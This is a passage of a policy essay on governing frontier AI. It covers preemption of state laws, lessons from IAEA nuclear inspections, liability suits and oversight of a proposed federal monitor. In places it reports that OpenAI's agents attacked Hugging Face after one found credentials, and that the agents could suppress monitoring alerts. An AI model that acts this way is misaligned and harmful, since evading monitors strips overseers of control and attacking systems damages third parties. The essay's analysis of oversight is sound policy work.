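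Supporters of a national rule say that companies can't easily follow many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so it is a poor measure of the cost of complying with a few frontier safety laws.

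Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argues in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. Frontier developers already face reporting rules in both California and New York, but the two sets of rules are very similar, so the burden of conflicting rules seems modest for now. It could grow if many more states passed their own versions.

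On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill that would override only weaker state laws. Deciding which law is weaker would be difficult if one had a shorter reporting deadline and the other covered more incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

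### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking the claims of governments that may want to deceive it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept the agency's inspections.

A country first declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then compare its records with their own measurements and use cameras and seals to detect changes between visits. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 80 left. If inspectors find only 70, the country has to explain the difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

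This method shows whether a declaration is accurate, but it can miss what the country left out. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Helped by information from a defector and foreign intelligence services, they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. An AI auditor who checks only the training runs on a developer's list could likewise miss runs the developer left off it.

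In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in response. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles that can reveal undeclared work. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 but stopped in 2006, when the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

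The IAEA can't impose sanctions itself. Its 35-member board can report violations to the Security Council, which decides what to do. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, but took no action after the board reported Syria in 2011. Good inspections can therefore achieve little if the body that receives the findings is divided.

Several parts of nuclear safeguards don't transfer to AI. Inspectors can notice that plutonium is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. Training leaves no particles for inspectors to find, and the same data centre can train a dangerous model or run a harmless service. No fixed amount of computing can serve as a threshold the way 8 kilograms of plutonium does, because better methods keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires. AI incidents can also develop faster than inspectors can act. OpenAI's agents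 attacked Hugging Face in large numbers the day after one of them found its credentials.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, since few companies make them and inspectors can count them. A chip register could show that a developer had enough capacity for an undeclared training run, but not whether one took place. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because a national regulator can compel companies within its own country, while the IAEA needs the consent of sovereign states.

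### Courts as a substitute

A legislature could give a monitoring body few powers and let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, can afford to pay for the harm, and are likely to face a lawsuit. AI developers usually meet the first condition, but they may not meet the other two.

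Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. The threat of liability would therefore give it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims of smaller harms might never sue if they couldn't tell which model was involved.

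Courts can also act before a catastrophe. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

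According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The office accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. In AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

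California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

If the case goes ahead, California could obtain internal documents and question employees under oath. That might reveal who approved the restart of testing in July, which METR's investigation didn't establish. But a lawsuit can take years, and a settlement could leave much of the evidence private. A judge also decides whether a company broke the law, which may be a different question from whether its next model is safe.

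The suit could also discourage voluntary disclosure. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that had published less would have given him less evidence. A law could reduce this problem by barring the use of prompt, honest safety reports as evidence in lawsuits, while letting the state prove the same conduct from other records.

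### Who checks the monitor

The quickest check on a mistaken order is an appeal inside the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Commerce Department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The department would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. But it would choose the hearing officer, so it would be judging its own decision.

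Judicial review is more independent. The bill would let a developer challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The judge would mainly check whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons, rather than decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. The court couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken provisional order could therefore stop a company's work for up to 45 days before any judge considered the evidence.

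Lawsuits by developers would also correct only orders that are too strict, because a developer won't complain if the regulator ignores a danger. The FRONTIER Act gives the public no express right to challenge a failure to act.

A legislature's auditors can look for that kind of failure. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. The office could usefully also review a random sample of incident reports that Commerce had closed without action. If 8 of 50 had deserved an investigation, Congress would know that Commerce was missing serious problems, even though no company had complained.

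Expiry dates are useful for individual orders because officials must justify any extension. They are riskier for the monitoring body itself. In July 2023, an American programme that inspected chemical plants for terrorism risks lapsed after one senator blocked a quick vote to renew it, and its inspectors lost their legal authority. A safer arrangement would require the legislature to review the monitoring body every few years but keep its powers in force until a majority voted to change them.
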